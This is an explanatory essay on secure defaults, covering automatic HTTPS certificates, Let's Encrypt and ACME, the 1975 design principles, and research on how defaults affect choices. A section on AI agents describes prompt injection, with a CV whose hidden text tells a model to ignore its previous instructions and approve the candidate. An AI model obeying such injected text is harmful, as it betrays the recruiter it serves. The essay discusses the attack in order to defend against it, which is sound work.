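# Making the secure option the default: web encryption, passkeys and AI agents

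## What a default is and who sets it

In 2015, website owners had to set up encryption themselves. Browsers fetch web pages by HTTP, a protocol that lets anyone on the network path read or alter the traffic. HTTPS is the encrypted and authenticated form of HTTP, and it needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. The certificate authorities that issue these statements mostly sold them, although one, StartCom, gave them away for non-commercial sites. As *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes, the owner had to generate a private key, create a signing request, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days), and then configure the server, often by blindly following a tutorial. The certificate expired after about a year, and the owner had to repeat the process.

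Today, once a customer of Netlify, a website hosting company, attaches a domain name to a site, Netlify automatically obtains, installs and renews the certificate.

A default is what happens when the person who could choose does nothing, and a secure default keeps the protection on in that case. A website owner who did nothing in 2015 had an unencrypted site, whereas Netlify now encrypts a site without the owner having to do anything. Several security measures spread widely only once people no longer had to choose them. Makers of AI products now face the same design decision when they set whether a program that acts on a user's behalf asks before it acts, what it can access when it starts, and which restrictions a newly released model carries.

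A protection is opt-in if someone must switch it on, and opt-out if it is on until someone switches it off. The two can otherwise be nearly identical, as they were at Netlify. In January 2016, Netlify's *A World's First. Free SSL with Let's Encrypt* announced free certificates from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority. The post described "promoting security as a default" as important to the company, but the feature was opt-in because site owners still had to open a tab and click. Two and a half years later, Netlify (2018) began requesting the same free certificates automatically for all new sites, so owners no longer had to click.

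When a default changes, the new setting often applies only to people who arrive afterwards. Owners of older Netlify sites without HTTPS still had to follow instructions to get it. The 2018 announcement also mentions no way to turn HTTPS off. For new customers, the change was closer to a rule than to a default, because a default lets people choose something else.

That way out is a bypass, a deliberate step a user takes to set a protection aside, such as clicking past a browser's warning about a bad certificate. A fallback is the older, weaker method that still works when the secure one fails or the user declines it. Plain HTTP is the fallback for HTTPS, and it can remain available long after the better method arrives. Until July 2018, a site on one of Netlify's own addresses was available over both, so a visitor who followed an old HTTP link got the unencrypted version. Netlify then started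 to redirect those visitors to HTTPS and to tell browsers, through a header, to contact the site only over HTTPS.

Protections also make mistakes. A false alarm is a harmless action that a protection blocks or warns about, and a miss is a harmful action that it lets through. When a browser warns about an expired certificate, often the site's owner has simply forgotten to renew it and there is no attacker, so the warning is a false alarm. People who see many such warnings stop reading them. This loss of attention to a frequent warning or prompt is called habituation. It is dangerous because the rare warning that matters looks just like the others.

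### Two principles from 1975

The reasoning behind secure defaults is older than the web. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about keeping users of a shared computer out of each other's files. Nobody then had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. The paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, instead sets out eight design principles drawn from experience, two of which matter most for defaults.

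Saltzer and Schroeder called one of their design principles "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. The principle is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access unless someone has granted it, and its rules list the conditions for access. The opposite design allows access except in the cases its rules list.

Part of the argument is that people will overlook some of the files in a large system. Those files stay closed only if the system denies access by default.

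Fail-safe defaults wrongly refuse access more often in return for wrongly granting it less often, on the ground that people notice wrongful refusals quickly. Suppose an administrator leaves a clerk off the list of people allowed to open a file. The clerk cannot work, complains, and the administrator corrects the list the same day. If the list instead names the people to keep out, anyone left off by mistake can read the file, and the error may go unnoticed for years because it doesn't disrupt anyone's work. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

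A fail-safe default, as Saltzer and Schroeder used the term, is slightly narrower than a secure default. It applies when a system's rules don't cover a request. A secure default applies whenever a person hasn't made a choice, whether about access to a file or the encryption of a page. With either default, an overlooked rule or setting leaves the safer option in place.

The other principle, "psychological acceptability", requires an interface easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly." Saltzer and Schroeder added that the mechanism should match users' existing picture of what they want to protect, because people who must translate that picture into unfamiliar settings will make errors.

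The two principles can conflict, because refusing by default also interrupts legitimate users, and somebody has to resolve each interruption. An airline example from the same paper shows when this is tolerable. The airline may let a reservation agent book and cancel seats for passengers the agent can name, but not print the whole passenger list. If the police ask for a list, the agent has to go to a manager. The airline wants a manager to review such requests, and they are presumably rare. If the agent needed the list ten times a day for ordinary work, the manager would soon approve requests without looking or give the agent the permission outright, and the refusal would no longer protect anything.

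Complete mediation, another principle on the 1975 list, adds to the difficulty. It requires the system to check every access to every object, and designers should be sceptical of proposals to save effort by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority behind that answer may have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of the machine's speed, but when a person supplies the answer, remembering it is also the obvious way to reduce interruptions. The most convenient fix for an annoying protection is therefore one they had already marked as risky.

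The two principles do not always conflict. How much they do depends largely on how often the secure option needs a person to respond. HTTPS on a well-run site needs no response from visitors, so it does not interrupt them. It can still create work for the site's owner. GitHub tells people who publish websites on its service that a page served over HTTPS may have trouble loading images it still requests over HTTP, but the owner only has to fix those links once.

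### Who does the choosing

For a single protection there are usually several people who could choose, and the word "user" tends to hide this.

Aas and colleagues point out that end users, the people visiting a website, benefit from HTTPS without taking any action as long as the certificate is valid. They have to make a choice only when something goes wrong and the browser shows a warning. Someone who has probably never heard of certificates must then decide whether to turn back or click through.

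The administrator or site owner chooses on behalf of others. GitHub's "Enforce HTTPS" setting redirects visitors from plain HTTP to the encrypted version of a site, and only people with admin permissions for the project can change it. At GitLab, which offers a similar service, automatic certificates for a site with its own domain are still opt-in, and the owner must turn them on in the domain's settings. If an organisation runs GitLab on its own servers, its administrator must first enable the feature.

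The developer or vendor sets the default that others start with. Caddy is a web server, a program that answers browsers' requests. *Automatic HTTPS* describes how Caddy serves all sites over HTTPS by default, renews their certificates and redirects HTTP traffic to HTTPS. People who install Caddy therefore get encryption without having to think about it.

These positions are unequal, because a vendor's decision applies to everyone downstream who does nothing. In April 2016 WordPress.com, a hosting service for blogs and other sites, switched on encryption for all the sites it hosted under their owners' domain names, over a million of them according to Fortune (2016). Barry Abrahamson, a systems engineer at its parent company, told owners in the announcement that "you won't need to do a thing" (quoted in Security Affairs' *WordPress pushes Free HTTPS Encryption for all its blogs*). If the company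 had published instructions instead, each owner would have had to hear about HTTPS, see the point of it, find the time and carry out the steps correctly, and some would have dropped out at every stage. Building an automatic system is harder than any one owner's task, but a company does it once, and it covers people who never learn that there was a decision to make.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and government agencies from eleven other countries have made this argument about software in general, in joint guidance to manufacturers updated in October 2023. The guidance criticizes the "hardening guide", a document telling customers which settings to change after they have bought a product. Some guides are hard to find. Others assume long experience in security or require the customer to write software, and some would not stop an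 attacker even if the customer followed them in full. Millions of customers, many of them short of staff and money, each have to repeat the work, whereas an investment by one of the comparatively few manufacturers benefits many customers at once.

Under the agencies' definition, a "secure by default" product must resist common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge, and must make customers acutely aware that departing from the safe settings raises their risk. The agencies want the same approach for developers, who are themselves customers of other people's code. They say a manufacturer should give its programmers "safe building blocks", so that the ordinary way of writing a feature is also the safe way.

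The guidance is advocacy, based on the agencies' experience rather than on measurements. The agencies also acknowledge that vendors have not generally used their position in this way. Manufacturers often leave features on because that makes a product easier to use, and leave security controls off. The 1975 argument about errors helps explain the incentive. Customers call support right away when a product blocks something they want to do, but they have no reason to call when a setting allows too much access. Setting defaults centrally also multiplies mistakes, because an insecure default affects every customer who doesn't change it. Even a good default will be wrong for some customers, so products usually include a way to bypass it.

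The agencies give less definite guidance on what should happen after a customer uses the bypass. They recommend timely and repeated alerts, like the chime in a car when a seat belt is unfastened, but they also want manufacturers to avoid "alert fatigue", another term for habituation. They leave the question of how to do both to innovation.

### AI agents, sandboxes and prompt injection

The same guidance covers makers of AI systems, though it says some practices may need adapting. An AI agent is an AI model that can use tools, for instance to run commands or browse, as well as write text. The model produces a request, such as to open a file, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result for the model to use in its next step. A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach, whatever the program attempts. The idea is an old one: Saltzer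 and Schroeder's glossary defined "confinement" as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it could not release them. Sandboxes are a pressing need for agents because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads to turn it from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, a technical director there, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

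A language model may follow instructions in a candidate's CV because it receives the CV and the recruiter's instructions as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to give such material less weight, which makes the attack harder, but nothing in the model enforces a boundary between the two. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. If the model can use tools, the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. He therefore puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do even after an attack succeeds.

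He likes the simplicity of a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing material from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. This is close to least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, under which every program runs with the fewest privileges its job requires. The rule also has the drawback that the airline faced. A user who wanted the agent to read a stranger's message and then put the proposed meeting in a private calendar would have to allow it or add the meeting by hand.

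## What experiments show about the power of defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder, like the agencies that wrote the 2023 guidance, based their case for safe defaults on experience. Economists and psychologists have measured how defaults affect people's choices, though mostly in pension plans, donor registers and shopping. They use the term "choice architecture" for how options are arranged and presented, including which one is the default.

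### A pension plan that enrolled people automatically

An American 401(k) plan is a retirement account, run through an employer, into which employees pay part of their salary. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees hired before and after a large company switched its plan from voluntary sign-up to automatic enrollment with the right to leave. Choi, Laibson and colleagues summarized the result as a 48 percentage point rise in participation among new hires. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives a smaller gap, 86% against 50%, presumably because it uses a different group of earlier employees for comparison.

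Fifteen months after the change, participation across the whole workforce had risen by only 11 percentage points. The new default applied only to new employees. Existing employees who had never signed up still had to do so themselves, like the owners of older Netlify sites.

Madrian and Shea also found that a substantial share of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had preselected, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. People who do nothing accept every setting that comes with the default, including ones that hardly anyone would choose.

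The company did not assign employees to the two arrangements at random, so the people it hired before and after the change might have differed in other ways. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a later experiment that avoided this problem. It took place at one of the largest private firms in Afghanistan, which was introducing a savings account linked to salaries. According to the discussion-paper version, by Callen, Blumenstock and Ghani, the researchers randomly assigned each of 949 employees a default contribution of either 5% of salary or nothing. Employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. To get the same increase with money alone, the employer would have had to add 50% to whatever employees saved.

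### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

One explanation for such results is that keeping the default saves effort. Changing it can mean finding and posting a form, and it also means working out what one wants, which may be harder. Another explanation is that people take the default as a recommendation, assuming that whoever set it thinks it is the better option. Madrian and Shea suspected that inertia and employees' reading of the default as investment advice both contributed to their result.

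The remaining explanation is that people use the default as a reference point. They treat it as something they already have and judge the alternative by what they would give up. Because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, the alternative looks worse than it would if neither option were the default.

In *Partitioning Default Effects*, Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) tried to separate the three explanations with a choice between light bulbs. They asked members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had just renovated their home and fitted 18 new bulbs. Some participants imagined incandescent bulbs, which waste electricity and cost $9 for the set, while others imagined efficient compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost $54 for the set. The contractor offered to swap the bulbs for the other kind without charging for labour.

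The first experiment had 190 participants after exclusions. When incandescent bulbs were already in place, 43.8% chose them, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were in place. Dinner and colleagues then asked participants how much they agreed with three possible reasons for their choice: the contractor seemed to want it, most people would do the same, and it was easier. None of the answers predicted who kept the default.

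The participants' reasons helped explain the default's effect. Before choosing a light bulb, each participant typed every thought that came to mind about the decision, then marked it as for or against one of the bulbs. Dinner and colleagues were testing query theory, which holds that people make a choice by asking themselves for reasons on one side and then on the other. According to the theory, a default determines which side they consider first. The reasons they recall for that side make later ones harder to retrieve, so the first side ends up with more support.

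To measure this, they ranked each person's thoughts in the order of typing and computed

Order = 2 × (median rank of thoughts favouring the alternative − median rank of thoughts favouring the default) / number of thoughts.

If someone lists two thoughts in favour of the default and then two in favour of the alternative, the median ranks are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1, the maximum. The reverse order scores −1. Participants tended to list more advantages for whichever bulb was already installed, and to list them earlier. Those whose early thoughts favoured fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones 9.3% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rest. Once the analysis accounted for these thoughts, the default had no significant effect of its own.

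That did not show whether the thoughts caused the choice or merely accompanied it. To test this, Dinner and colleagues set the order of the thoughts themselves in the third experiment. When participants had to list reasons for the installed bulb first, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they had to list reasons for the other bulb first, the shift was only 7 points and not statistically significant.

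This is good evidence that a default can work by influencing which reasons people think of, but weaker evidence against the other two explanations. The choice was imaginary and the contractor did the work, so keeping the default saved little effort. People may also be poor judges of whether a contractor's apparent wishes influenced them. In the second experiment, participants who decided faster than the other half were no more likely to keep the default, but reading time in a survey is a poor substitute for the trouble of changing a real setting. Dinner and colleagues thought that all three causes contribute at times, to degrees that vary with the situation.

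The Afghan experiment supports that view, because effort mattered a great deal there. After further interventions to test competing explanations, Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that the effect came largely from the mental work of thinking through different savings plans and from present bias, the tendency to give the present too much weight against the future, which leads people to keep putting off even a small task.

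The reason people keep a default matters to designers. If people keep it because changing it is a nuisance, making it easier to change will weaken its effect. If they keep it because they see it as advice, its effect depends on whether they trust whoever set it.

### Organ donors

In a famous online experiment published in 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. Both groups could change the answer with a single mouse click, so the effort of filling in a form cannot explain the gap.

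Another group had no default and had to answer, and 79% of them agreed to donate. The opt-out default raised agreement only slightly above that level, so almost all of the difference between the two defaults came from the opt-in version, which lost people who would have agreed if asked directly. The same may hold for security measures that most people would accept if asked, but the experiment does not show what an opt-out default does when most people would rather refuse.

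Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Under opt-in laws, the share of people who counted as consenting to organ donation ran from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands. Under opt-out laws, it ran from 85.9% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. When the Netherlands set up its national donor register in 1998, it ran an education campaign and sent more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change.

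Opt-out countries count everyone who has not objected as consenting, including people who have never heard of the register. These percentages are therefore better evidence of how rarely people change a default than of what they want.

### The average effect, and how far it varies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combines 58 datasets from experiments that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The datasets cover 73,675 people, more than half of them from a single trial of energy tariffs in German households. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake of the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points.

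Results varied widely around the average. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 sets, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller ones on environmental choices. Two trained raters also scored every study on how strongly its design used each of the three mechanisms. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects, while the effort of switching made no measurable difference.

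Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against concluding that effort is unimportant, because the raters were guessing at participants' thoughts from descriptions of the experiments, and few experiments made switching laborious. Governments do make it laborious. Chile, for example, at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarized statement. Even with all these factors in the analysis, over 90% of the variation remained unexplained, so the 27-point average poorly predicts the effect of any particular default. *The Limits of Defaults* also describes recent results as smaller and less consistent than the early ones.

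The average could also be too high if disappointing experiments stayed unpublished. Such publication bias usually makes a plot of effect size against precision lopsided, because small studies with weak results are missing. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method that estimates which results are missing and fills them in. It added eight, which raised the average to 0.80 and suggests that the missing studies had found larger effects. A separate test found no significant lopsidedness. The researchers urged caution here too, because such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

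Researchers have publicly disputed how well nudges work. Nudges are changes to how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding any option or changing the financial incentives much. Examples include defaults, reminders and simpler forms. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of a little over 0.4 standard deviations, with some signs of publication bias. Months later, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al.) applied a stronger correction to the same data and reported an average effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. It also reported that the effects varied enough for some nudges to work even if the average one did not.

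For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full record of trials from two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. Across 126 trials, the nudges raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. They attributed most of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, made worse by small samples.

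Neither correction settles how well defaults work. The 0.04 is an average over many techniques, and the nudge units mostly rewrote letters and emails and rarely changed a default. If anything, their results cast doubt on hardening guides and security reminders, which also depend on a person reading a message and acting on it.

Defaults probably still have a real effect after correction for selective publication, and the best evidence is the individual experiments. The Afghan trial assigned people at random, involved their own salaries, and found a difference of 40 points. Selective publication could easily inflate the average of 58 results, but it is unlikely to explain an effect that large in a trial of 949 people. The corrected average is much less certain, and the results vary so widely that it would not help a designer much anyway.

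### From the recorded choice to the outcome

Defaults changed how many people joined pension plans and registered as donors far more than they changed the money people had at retirement or the number of transplants, which are the reasons joining and registering matter.

Registered donors may never donate, because families object, doctors hesitate to treat a failure to object as consent, or organs don't match a recipient. Johnson and Goldstein therefore also examined actual donations from 1991 to 2001, allowing for differences between countries in religion, education and transplant facilities. They estimated that an opt-out default raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. In a separate analysis of a broader set of countries, the estimated rise was 56%, from 10.8 to 16.9 per million. Either increase would save lives, but both are small compared with the difference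 in recorded consent. The opt-out country with the lowest consent rate was still nearly 60 percentage points above the opt-in country with the highest.

Comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effects of other national differences. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospitals and staff that make transplants possible. A more direct test is to follow a country as its law changes. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales and concluded, as their title states, that *Opt-out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates*. The evidence that defaults affect donations is much weaker than the evidence that they affect registration.

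Other factors weaken the effect of defaults on retirement saving. In Madrian and Shea's study, automatic enrolment very likely led some employees to save less, because they kept the preselected contribution rate when they would have chosen a higher one if they had signed up themselves. The gains also shrink over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and other colleagues analysed nine 401(k) plans over longer periods. Employees often left their jobs, sometimes before they had earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. After accounting for all this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6% of income.

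A default seems to lose more of its effect when more decisions lie between the setting and the result. For example, a dead person's organs reach a patient only if a family, a doctor and a hospital all act. HTTPS is a more favourable case because visitors don't have to do anything further. Sign-in is less favourable because a user can enrol a passkey, a sign-in key tied to one website, and keep typing the old password. For AI agents, a sandbox that is on by default works from the first command, but a default that only requires the user's approval still depends on what the user decides.

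### Attackers and unwilling users

If 86% of new hires join a pension plan, those people have their savings, and nobody sets out to exploit the other 14%. In security, attackers look for the people and machines that the default did not reach. A company that protects 95 of its 100 servers has removed less than 95% of its risk if an intruder can find one of the other five and move on from there. Attackers can also target protected users by forcing a connection to use a less secure fallback or by persuading someone to bypass the protection. They change their methods as a protection spreads, whereas the employees offered a pension plan are much the same each year. An experiment that measures how many people keep a secure setting in its first months therefore gives only an upper limit on what the setting achieves.

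The people in these studies also had little reason to resist. In one American poll, 85% approved of organ donation but only 28% had signed a donor card, so an opt-out default would have moved most of them in a direction they already favoured. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that defaults have less effect on people with strong preferences, but they lacked the data to test this. Security protections often run into strong preferences. Someone who sees a browser warning was trying to reach a page and still wants to see it, which is why experiments on warnings count how many people click through. An employee who dislikes a pension contribution only has to opt out once, whereas a programmer whose AI agent asks for approval before each command wants the command to run and has a new reason to turn off the prompts every time one appears.

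## Free, automatic certificates for websites

When work on Let's Encrypt began, critics complained that website certificates were too hard for site owners to use and weren't secure anyway. Aas and colleagues, who built Let's Encrypt, thought the difficulty was the more serious problem and blamed it for the small number of encrypted sites. In their view, the price and the work deterred most owners, who had no objection to encryption itself.

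### What a certificate proves and what it used to cost

When a browser connects to example.com over HTTPS, the server sends a public key and a certificate for that key. Without the certificate, an attacker on the network path could intercept the connection and send their own key, and the browser would then encrypt everything in a form the attacker could read. The browser checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the certificate names example.com and that it has not expired. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

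To issue an ordinary "domain-validated" certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, not who the applicant is or what the site is for.

In 2015, a one-year certificate for a single domain cost an average of $178 at the five largest certificate authorities that charged. Symantec charged $399, plus another $597 a year for a more modern type of key. StartCom issued free certificates but charged a fee to revoke them, or cancel them early, which an owner needs to do when a private key may have leaked. The fee became a problem when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to revoke certificates at once.

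Website owners had trouble installing and renewing certificates, as well as paying for them. According to research that Aas and colleagues collected, administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate they already had. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were configured correctly, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners also failed to renew about 20% of trusted certificates on time.

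### How ACME issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt replaced this procedure with ACME, the Automated Certificate Management Environment. It is a protocol through which a program on the owner's server, called the client, obtains certificates from a program at the authority. Suppose the owner of example.com runs a client for the first time:

1. The client creates a pair of keys for its account and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt. It signs its later requests with the private key, which shows that they come from the same applicant.
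2. The client sends an order for a certificate covering example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt returns a random token and a list of challenges, which are different ways of proving control of the domain.
4. The client picks the HTTP challenge, puts the token in a file at a prescribed address on example.com and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are right, the client has shown that it controls what example.com serves.
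6. The client sends a signing request with the public key that the website will use, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

The web server still has to be set up to use the certificate. Many clients leave that to the owner, but Certbot, a client from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, edits the settings of common web servers itself. It also runs checks and undoes its changes if a check fails. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the client orders a new certificate before the old one expires.

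An owner can also prove control by adding the token to the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. Let's Encrypt requires this for a "wildcard" certificate, which covers every name under a domain. Of the 266 million challenges that clients completed in the 90 days before 22 September 2019, 86% used a file and 13% used the DNS.

Let's Encrypt staff cannot issue certificates by hand or make exceptions. Aas and colleagues designed the system this way because human error had led other authorities to issue certificates to the wrong people.

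The automated checks have also had flaws. In early 2018 Franz Rosén found one in a challenge used by Let's Encrypt. The challenge relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own, and many companies did not. A customer could therefore pass the challenge for somebody else's site on the same server. Let's Encrypt switched the challenge off immediately, allowed it again for a few providers known to be safe, and eventually replaced it. Because Let's Encrypt ran the challenge centrally, it could withdraw it without waiting for millions of site owners to act.

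### Why the certificates last 90 days

In 2015, industry rules let a certificate last up to 39 months (*Pros and cons of 90-day certificate lifetimes*, a Let's Encrypt forum thread), but Let's Encrypt offered only 90 days. *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?* (Aas, 2015) gives two reasons for the shorter lifetime. It limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key or wrongly issued certificate, and it gives owners more reason to automate renewal. Ninety-day certificates were already in use, accounting for 29% of the encrypted connections that Firefox measured.

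A website owner can tolerate an hour of tedious work once a year, but few will do it every quarter when a program can do it for them. The 90-day lifetime therefore encouraged automation, but was long enough that owners could still renew certificates manually. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that making HTTPS available to everyone mattered more than automation, and in 2015 automation tools were still new.

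Unlike most protections, a certificate stops working unless someone renews it. If a site's owner installs one by hand and forgets about it, browsers will show warnings on the site three months later. A client that renews certificates automatically keeps the protection on without further work from the owner. The short lifetime gave owners a reason to set up such a client, which they had to do only once.

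Some users wanted certificates that lasted longer. A forum reply in *Maximum (and minimum) certificate lifetimes?* argued that shorter lifetimes would help even people who renew by hand, because people get better at a task they do six times a year than at one they do annually. That may be true, but they would also have more opportunities to forget. The reply's better argument is that the standard client tries to renew at day 60, which leaves 30 days to fix a failure before the certificate expires.

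The rest of the industry has now adopted shorter certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, a consortium that sets rules for certificates, approved them in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour and five abstained. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour.

The main argument for the change is that a certificate reflects the facts on the day an authority issued it. If someone sells a domain, for instance, the old owner may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner's site until the certificate expires. Revocation is supposed to deal with such cases, but authorities often act too slowly and browsers often don't receive the update. Browsers enforce expiry dates far more reliably. The ballot lists better automation only as a side benefit.

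Helme, a security blogger, sets out the industry's timetable, and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives its own:

| From | Longest lifetime the industry allows | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
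| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Owners who want shorter certificates sooner can already opt in to ones that last 45 days or six days. Let's Encrypt will also require owners to prove control of their domains more often. A client can now reuse a successful challenge for 30 days, but from February 2028 it can do so for only seven hours. To make this easier, Let's Encrypt is helping to standardise a challenge that an owner sets up once in the DNS and never has to change. The rules will still allow manual renewal, but few owners will want to do it every six weeks.

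### Certbot against the manual method

*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Certbot makes encryption easier to set up. In the study, 31 computer science students each secured a web server twice, once with Certbot and once by the traditional method, with about half starting with each. Because every student tried both methods, differences in skill between students could not explain the result.

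The students first logged in to a remote server and put some web pages on it, as a test of basic skills. They then had to obtain a certificate, configure the server to use it and check the result with a public testing tool. Of the 31 students, 28 succeeded with Certbot and 16 succeeded by the traditional manual method. All 16 also succeeded with Certbot, and their median time was 18 minutes with it and 65 minutes without it.

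People failed at configuring Apache, the web server program, rather than at the cryptographic steps. Everyone who got as far as creating a signing request by hand managed it. But three students couldn't configure Apache to serve the file that proved ownership. Others put the certificate where Apache couldn't use it, forgot to switch on a module, or edited the settings so that Apache wouldn't start. Certbot took over seven steps and added two simple ones. The most valuable part was its work on Apache's settings, a problem that making certificates free would not have solved.

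The finished servers also show how much people rely on a tool's defaults. Certbot turned on forward secrecy, which keeps recorded traffic unreadable even if someone later steals the server's key. It was fully working on all 16 Certbot servers, compared with 13 of the 16 configured by hand. Neither method automatically set up the header that tells browsers to use only HTTPS, and only three students added it under each method.

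Certbot didn't suggest adding the "www" version of a site's name to its certificate. Most sites work at both example.com and www.example.com, but a certificate for only one causes a warning at the other. Of the 28 students who succeeded with Certbot, 13 covered only one name, compared with four of 17 using the traditional method, where the tutorials gave an example with both. The difference was not statistically significant, but three of the 16 Certbot servers in the comparison ended up with a certificate that didn't match the site's name. Tiefenau and colleagues recommended that Certbot offer to cover both names.

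Students also found Certbot less transparent. One called it a black box, and another found the lack of transparency worrying in a security tool. None of them used the option that makes Certbot describe its actions in more detail.

Students don't fully represent professional administrators, who would presumably have less trouble with file permissions. The study also mistakenly allowed three hours for the manual task and only two for Certbot, but if anything this worked against Certbot, and only two students reached the limit. Certbot's advantage was clearest among less experienced students. Of the seven students who had configured six or more servers, six succeeded with both methods.

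A smaller study by Bernhard and others, from about the same time, was less conclusive. In its first experiment, none of nine participants completed the traditional task and four completed the Let's Encrypt one. In the second, with more skilled participants, three of five completed each task. The samples are too small to contradict the larger trial, though the results fit its finding that automation helps beginners most.

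### Hosting companies and who paid

A site owner still has to hear about Certbot and run it. Many owners of small sites can't install it because they rent space from a hosting company that controls the server. Before Let's Encrypt, these companies often offered no HTTPS, or asked customers to upload a certificate bought elsewhere.

By 2019 around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some, including the website builders Squarespace and Wix, turned it on for all customers. Unified Layer, the network behind Bluehost and several other brands, had the largest share, with nearly 34 million sites, or 27% of publicly reachable names with Let's Encrypt certificates. cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies install for their customers, requested certificates for about half of the domains that Let's Encrypt covered.

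These companies could do this because the certificates were free. At the average list price of 2015, certificates for 34 million sites would have cost about $6 billion a year. A company buying that many would have negotiated a large discount, but even a few dollars per site would have given it a reason to charge extra for encryption. Free certificates depended on automation, since no charity could have paid staff to check millions of applications. Aas and colleagues argue that nobody before Let's Encrypt had combined free certificates with automation.

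Automatic provision accounts for only part of Let's Encrypt's use. Aas and colleagues attribute 34% of the names with Let's Encrypt certificates to the largest providers that switched it on for all their customers. Half of the names were on ten networks, but several of those networks belonged to companies such as Amazon and OVH, many of whose customers had chosen Let's Encrypt themselves.

Let's Encrypt still grew quickly. According to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG, 2025), the non-profit that runs it, Let's Encrypt issued its first trusted certificate on 14 September 2015 and its millionth in March 2016. In September 2018 it issued a million in one day, helped by Squarespace and the online shop platform Shopify, and at the end of September 2025 it passed ten million in a day.

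Those figures overstate the number of sites, because a site that renews every 60 days uses about six certificates a year. The move to 45 days will raise issuance again even if no new site appears. The count of websites is more informative. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, put it at 762 million, up from 492 million a year earlier. ISRG believes its recent growth in issuance mostly follows the growth of the web, but a rise of more than half in a year seems too fast for that to explain all of it.

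Not every certificate ends up protecting a website. Tiefenau and colleagues cite research by Manousis and others, who found that only half of the domains that had obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate presented a valid one on the standard HTTPS port. Some of the remaining certificates may have served other purposes, but the researchers saw evidence of serious misconfiguration. The share of page loads that were encrypted is a better measure of what visitors gained, although changes in browsers also affected it.

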